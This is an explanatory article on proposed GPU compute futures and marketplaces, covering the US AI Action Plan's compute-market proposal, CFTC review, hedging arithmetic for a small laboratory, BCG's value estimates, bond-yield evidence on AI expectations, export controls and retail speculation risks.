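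After R1, one-year H100 rents took until early 2026 to pass their late-2024 level again. A lender whose loan was backed by a fixed-price customer contract would have collected its payments throughout. If futures had existed, a trader who bought H100 time at $2.00 an hour in late 2024 would have been down 30 cents an hour before being up 35 cents in March 2026. A trader with a small margin deposit would have lost the position before the recovery.

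Growing demand does not guarantee high rents either. Research Affiliates points to the fibre glut that hurt Enron's bandwidth market. Internet traffic was growing fast, but each telecoms company kept building to avoid falling behind. If demand for GPU-hours rises by 41% while cloud companies double the number of GPUs, a fleet that was fully rented before the expansion would be about 30% idle after it, and neoclouds would have to cut their rents to fill it.

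## The US proposal to widen access to compute through a financial market

In July 2025, ten months before CME announced its GPU futures, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed a financial market for compute. Friedman noted at the time that the proposal comes first among the plan's recommendations on open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan argues that companies wanting large-scale compute must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which are "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". It adds that America has solved this problem for other goods with "spot and forward markets". According to the plan, the federal government can help a similar market for compute mature by working with industry, the standards institute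 NIST, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The proposal sets no budget or deadline.

### What the government has done since

The CFTC has taken the most visible steps, although the clause does not mention the agency. Its August 2026 request for comment cited the plan's aim of helping start-ups and academics. The CFTC asked no questions about either group, but it did ask whether futures would change how cloud companies allocate capacity among customers. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, point out in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* that the request proposes no new rules.

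On the day the CFTC issued the request, President Trump hosted its new Innovation Advisory Committee at the White House. The members Kutler names include the chief executives of CME, ICE, Nasdaq and several cryptocurrency companies. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said a market could turn compute from "a costly and unpredictable input" into a commodity with reliable prices. A month later, the CFTC extended its review of CME's contracts, and no regulated futures appear to have started trading since.

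The government also has a more direct way to give researchers and educators compute. The NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) for this purpose in 2024, according to a House Science Committee (2026) briefing for a January hearing on the Action Plan. The plan recommends putting NAIRR on a "lean and sustainable" footing, the American Institute of Physics reports.

### What a small laboratory gains from each market

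A small laboratory may be unable to afford the rent for GPUs, or the rent may rise before its project starts. The contract may last longer than the project, or there may be no GPUs to rent. The Action Plan's clause mainly addresses long contracts, while the futures awaiting approval address only changes in the rent.

Suppose a university laboratory needs 64 H100s for three months, starting in six months. That is 140,160 GPU-hours, which would cost $420,480 at $3.00 an hour. A one-year reservation at $2.40 is cheaper by the hour but costs $1.35 million in total. If the cloud company wants 25% upfront, the first payment is $336,384.

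The laboratory could buy 192 futures contracts at $3.00, 64 for each month. If the rent rises to $4.00, it pays $560,640 for its GPUs and gains $140,160 on the futures, so the project still costs $420,480. If it can't find any GPUs to rent, it still gains the $140,160 but can't run the experiment. If the futures price drops to $2.40 before the project starts, the laboratory has to post $84,096 in margin, which a university may not be able to take from a research grant.

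An option would suit the laboratory better. The buyer of an option pays a fee for the right, but not the obligation, to use a set price. At a hypothetical fee of 20 cents an hour, the laboratory would pay $28,032 at the start and face no margin calls. Architect plans to offer options but has not launched them.

A market that delivers GPU time would let the laboratory buy exactly three months of it. The Action Plan's phrase "spot and forward markets" covers such a market, since a forward contract can end in delivery. Neither CME's proposed futures nor the ones EconoTimes describes from ICE and Ornn would provide any GPU time.

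The laboratory could also combine resale with futures. Suppose it signs the one-year contract at $2.40, uses three months and resells the other nine, or 420,480 hours. If rents have fallen to $1.50, it gets back $630,720, and the three months it used cost $714,816. If it had also sold futures at $2.40 on the nine months, it would gain another $378,432. The three months would then cost $336,384, or $2.40 an hour. The laboratory would still need the deposit, cash for margin and a cloud company willing to accept it as a customer for a year.

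| Source of help | What the laboratory gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-settled futures | A known price | GPUs, and perhaps cash for margin |
| Options | A maximum price for a fixed fee | GPUs |
| Marketplace with delivery | GPUs for only as long as it needs them | Protection from higher rents until it buys |
| Right to resell | A way out of a long contract | The deposit, and certainty about the resale price |
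| Reservation at an index-linked rent | GPUs held for it | Protection from higher rents, unless it adds futures |
| NAIRR | Compute without having to rent it | A guarantee of a place; the pilot serves researchers and educators, not start-ups in general |

Except for NAIRR, nothing in the table makes compute much cheaper. A month on 1,000 H100s costs about $2.2 million at $3.00 an hour, and a laboratory that hedges at that price still has to pay the $2.2 million. Small customers can already rent by the hour without a commitment, and in late November posted prices for an H100 started at $1.99 an hour. The plan's criticism applies best to large networked clusters and to periods when on-demand GPUs have sold out.

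Older hardware may help more. Kutler reports that Compute Exchange, the sister company of CME's index partner Silicon Data, opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July 2026. A laboratory with its own server room could buy chips that a large developer no longer wants, although the shortage has kept even H100s expensive.

### Who gets the GPUs in a shortage

If GPU rents rise from $3.00 to $4.50 an hour, a laboratory with a fixed grant can afford a third fewer hours. A company that runs a popular coding agent can raise its prices or use its investors' money. Academics and young start-ups are therefore likely to drop out first, and a public market would probably speed this up, because the GPUs would go to whoever bids the most.

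Hedging would help customers who had planned ahead, but it can't create GPUs. Suppose a region has 1,000 GPUs to rent and its customers want 1,200. Even if every customer had bought futures, demand for 200 GPUs would go unmet. Payouts from the futures would also give customers more money to bid for the 1,000, which could push the rent higher. A start-up founded during the shortage could not have hedged against it.

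Private allocation is not obviously better for small customers than an open marketplace. Cloud companies choosing whom to serve tend to favour large accounts that commit for years, whereas a marketplace would at least let a small laboratory buy a few days of computing at the going rate. Academic jobs can also often wait. BCG, the consulting firm that published Belt and Thomas's study, expects customers who can wait to pay less for tokens. The same would apply to a laboratory that can run its experiments at weekends, although weekend prices may also stay high during a long shortage.

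Cash settlement has one advantage over physical delivery for small customers. A rich developer could buy every available cash-settled futures contract for March without taking any GPUs off the market. If the contracts required delivery, the developer could use them to secure machines that smaller laboratories also wanted. A market built for delivery would therefore need position limits to prevent this as well as manipulation.

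### Would hedging lead to more data centres?

Don Wilson of DRW told the CFTC's committee that compute futures are "essential to reducing the cost of capital" and would help America in its race with China. In this view, a cloud company that can lock in its future rents borrows more cheaply and builds more, and the extra supply eventually lowers rents for everyone. This is probably the most important way futures could help small laboratories.

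BCG's figures suggest that the effect would be modest. It expects companies to invest $3.6 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and estimates that a reliable forward curve would save them $116 billion in interest. If they spent all the savings on more data centres, capacity would grow by about 3%. If a 1% fall in rent attracts about 1% more use, a $3.00 rent would fall by about 9 cents.

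The immediate effect could be even smaller, because chip and memory makers are already selling all they can produce and grid connections take years. While those limits last, cheaper credit may mainly let cloud companies pay more for the same chips. Much of the benefit would then go to Nvidia and its suppliers.

Futures could also restrain overbuilding. Suppose a new site needs $2.00 an hour to break even and futures for its first years trade at $2.40. The owner builds it and sells futures to lock in the difference. As others do the same, their selling pushes the price below $2.00, and the next developer sees that another site would lose money. Today that developer might not learn of its rivals' plans until everyone had built.

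This warning reaches only as far ahead as people trade. A data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, and CME plans to list contracts covering the next 36 months. For a site that opens two years from now, those contracts would cover only the first year of operation, and prices for the most distant months would be based on the fewest trades. Whether most large projects go ahead would still depend on long-term private contracts.

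Futures might also encourage overbuilding if speculators were too optimistic. Developers could sell them years of future rent at high prices and build sites that nobody would otherwise have funded. In a glut, the speculators would bear much of the loss instead of the developers, while small laboratories would benefit from renting the surplus GPUs cheaply.

### Bargaining with hyperscalers

A public price helps a customer negotiate only if the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose a hyperscaler offers a start-up H100s at $4.00 an hour while the index is at $3.00. The start-up keeps its data with the hyperscaler, and moving would cost $150,000. If it needs 100,000 GPU-hours, paying the index price would save it only $100,000, so the hyperscaler can ignore the index. If it needs 500,000 hours, it would save $500,000, and its threat to leave is credible. A published price therefore helps medium-sized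 customers more than the smallest ones, who already see posted prices but have little to bargain with.

Cloud companies would see the public price too. One that charges $2.70 when the index is at $3.00 may raise its rent. The CFTC worries about "preferential pricing arrangements", in which dominant companies treat some customers better than others. An index would show customers whether they pay more than average, but not who pays less or why.

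Financial firms are the most likely to gain, since brokers earn commissions whether compute rents rise or fall. Large commodity brokers are preparing to offer derivatives tied to the cost of compute, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*. One of them, BGC Group, opened a compute division in June 2026.

Some firms have interests in several parts of the market. Wilson, whose firm owns a stake in Silicon Data, also co-founded Compute Exchange, and Carmen Li runs both companies. Wilson says the indices use data from Compute Exchange and many neoclouds, and he calls them "robust" and hard to manipulate. He has also called it a mistake to delay the futures for a long comment period. He may be right about the indices, but he would profit from the futures launch. A small laboratory trading against firms like his would know much less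 about the market than they do, though this matters less if it only wants to fix a cost and hold the contract until it expires.

### BCG's $140 billion

BCG estimates that a more liquid compute market could unlock up to $140 billion a year in "dark value", its term for value that inefficient markets leave uncollected. The estimate is not based on observed compute trading.

The larger part is $66–97 billion a year from what BCG calls optimisation and trading. BCG's earlier research found that traders can capture 3–4% of any market's size by exploiting its complexity. BCG applies this percentage to a compute market it expects to be worth $2.2–2.4 trillion in 2030. Because that total appears to count some compute more than once, the estimate is probably too high.

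The rest comes from cheaper borrowing, which BCG estimates at about $26 billion a year, or more than $40 billion if investment reaches $6 trillion. The headline figure of $140 billion seems to be the sum of the highest values in both ranges. With BCG's central forecast for investment, the total is $92–123 billion.

By a rough calculation, BCG's estimate of $116 billion in borrowing savings requires a forward curve to cut interest rates by about two percentage points. BCG assumes that loans cover 70% of the $3.6 trillion, or about $2.5 trillion, and that borrowers repay them over four and a half years. On average they would owe about half of the $2.5 trillion, so the savings work out at about 2% a year. CoreWeave's borrowing costs fell by more than that without any futures.

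Little of this value would go to the people the Action Plan wants to help. BCG expects much of the gain from trading chips to go to data-centre companies and most of the gain from trading tokens to go to large businesses. It expects AI laboratories and other large users to benefit most from trading GPU rental. Part of the trading value would be a transfer rather than new wealth. If a trader buys GPU time for $2.50 from a company that doesn't know it could get $3.00, the trader's 50-cent gain comes from the seller.

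BCG sells advice to companies in this market and tells them that early movers will be best placed to benefit. Other large estimates also come from companies with a commercial interest in the market, such as Compute Exchange, which runs a marketplace and called its 2025 white paper *The $5 Trillion Opportunity*. Investors in index companies also have reason to expect a large market. Ornn, an index company, raised $33 million in June 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

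### A public forecast of AI demand

Once GPU futures trade, anyone will be able to look up the price of an hour on an H100 for a month two years away. The CFTC suggests that such prices could reveal trends in AI adoption. At present, a few AI laboratories and cloud companies hold much of the information about demand for AI.

The futures price would be easy to misread because it depends on supply and the risk premium as well as demand. Suppose the one-year H100 future falls from $2.60 to $2.00 in a week. Traders may expect less demand for AI, or they may have heard that Nvidia will release its next chip early. Several neoclouds may also have sold futures at once because their lenders told them to hedge, which would lower the price considerably in a market with few buyers.

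The people who know most about future demand might also avoid the market. An AI laboratory that planned to triple its use of compute could profit by buying futures first, but a large order might reveal its plans. If it signed a private contract instead, the public price would not reflect its demand until much later.

#### What bond yields show

Economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the much larger market for US government bonds. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for changes in bond yields, the annual return from holding a bond, around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

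In a standard economic model, the risk-free interest rate *r* is approximately

*r* = *δ* + *γ* × *g* + *p* − ½ × *γ*² × *σ*²,

where *δ* is people's impatience, *g* the growth they expect in their consumption, *γ* their aversion to risk, *σ*² the uncertainty about growth and *p* the yearly chance of an event that makes money worthless. People who expect to be much richer later see less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract their money. People who think they may not survive also save less. With *γ* at 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the interest rate by six percentage points, and a yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it by one.

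Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi found that the declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner than before. The declines remained when the economists dropped up to three releases, and those for longer-term bonds often remained statistically significant when they controlled for other economic news.

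Taken literally, the model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1. Extreme outcomes include unlimited plenty as well as extinction, since money would be worthless in both. But there are other explanations. Good news about AI may enrich wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence suggests that investors take AI's effects on the wider economy seriously, but it doesn't settle which effects they expect.

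#### What GPU futures could add

GPU futures would respond more directly to AI than bonds do, but they would leave out the most extreme possibilities entirely. Let *S* be the GPU rent on a future date and *M* the value that investors today place on a dollar in each possible future, which is zero if everyone is dead or everything is free. Because a forward contract costs nothing to enter, its fair price *F* is

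*F* = E[*M* × *S*] / E[*M*].

Possible futures in which *M* is zero add nothing to the top or bottom of this fraction. Andrews and Farboodi show that the same is true of any ratio of the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction within a year. Otherwise the H100 rents for either $3.00 or $1.00, with equal probability, and investors value a dollar equally at either price. The forward price is (0.45 × $3.00 + 0.45 × $1.00) ÷ 0.9, or $2.00, the same as it would be without the risk of extinction. Ignoring ordinary interest, a government bond that pays $1 in a year would be worth about 90 cents with the risk and $1 without it.

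CME's contracts reach only three years ahead, while government bonds run for up to 30, so GPU futures would be useful mainly for near-term questions, such as whether GPUs will still be scarce in 2028. A researcher could compare the two markets around a model release. If bond yields moved and GPU futures didn't, investors had probably changed their minds about something other than near-term demand for chips. Even a large move in GPU futures would need interpreting, because a more efficient model can reduce the need for GPUs or attract enough new use to increase it.

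### Export controls and identity checks

A cash-settled future pays its holder money, so a company that US export rules bar from buying AI chips could not use one to obtain computing power. In a marketplace for GPU time, however, buyers can use the hours to train a model.

In *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, Howard Herman points out that a fund's GPUs may also be controlled technology under US export rules. He proposes customer identity checks that include screening what the buyer intends to do with the chips.

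Resale makes such checks harder. Suppose a cloud company checks a start-up and rents it 64 GPUs for a year. The start-up resells two weeks of that time to a trading company, which resells it to a laboratory abroad. The cloud company has checked only the start-up, and the start-up may never learn who used the GPUs or what they ran. A marketplace that registers every buyer could do better than the private subletting that already happens. To be effective, it would also have to check who owns the trading company, and other marketplaces would have to do the same, or a rejected buyer would go elsewhere.

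The CFTC asks whether compute markets raise greater money-laundering and identity concerns than older commodity markets, and what difficulties brokers would face in checking customers. The consultation is about derivatives, so it may not lead to rules for companies that only resell GPU time. Strict checks would also burden those the Action Plan is meant to help. A large developer can employ lawyers to document its use of each cluster, while a laboratory that needs 64 GPUs for two weeks might spend almost as long on the paperwork as on the computing.

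### Retail speculation

CME's H100 contract, at a little over $2,000, is small enough for amateurs as well as small hedgers. The CFTC has asked whether they would face different risks in compute than in oil, because compute is geopolitically sensitive.

Suppose an amateur deposits $400 to buy one contract at $2.95. The government then announces that American cloud companies may no longer rent GPUs to customers in certain countries. The capacity those customers were using comes back on the market, and the futures price falls by 60 cents. The amateur loses $438, more than the deposit, because of a decision unrelated to how useful AI is.

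Savers might also buy GPU futures through funds. Herman concludes that a mutual fund could not consist mainly of physical GPUs, because US law requires mutual funds to invest mainly in securities. A commodity pool, which collects investors' money to trade futures, could hold GPU contracts once they exist. Such a pool might attract people who know only that AI is growing, and the price they pay could already reflect that growth.

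The Hyperliquid Policy Center proposes limits on positions and borrowing. It also proposes that exchanges show in dollars what the regular payments on a perpetual could cost, as EconoTimes reports. This disclosure would help amateurs, who may not realise that the payments can leave them with a loss even when they are right about the price. If buyers pay 0.05% of the contract's value every eight hours, holding it for a year costs about 55% of its value, so even a 50% rise in rents would leave a loss.

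Tushar Jain of the investment firm Multicoin Capital, a member of the CFTC's committee, wants an "innovation exemption" so that companies can test new compute contracts on a small scale first. This would limit the total amateurs could lose, but a small market is easier for one large trader to move.
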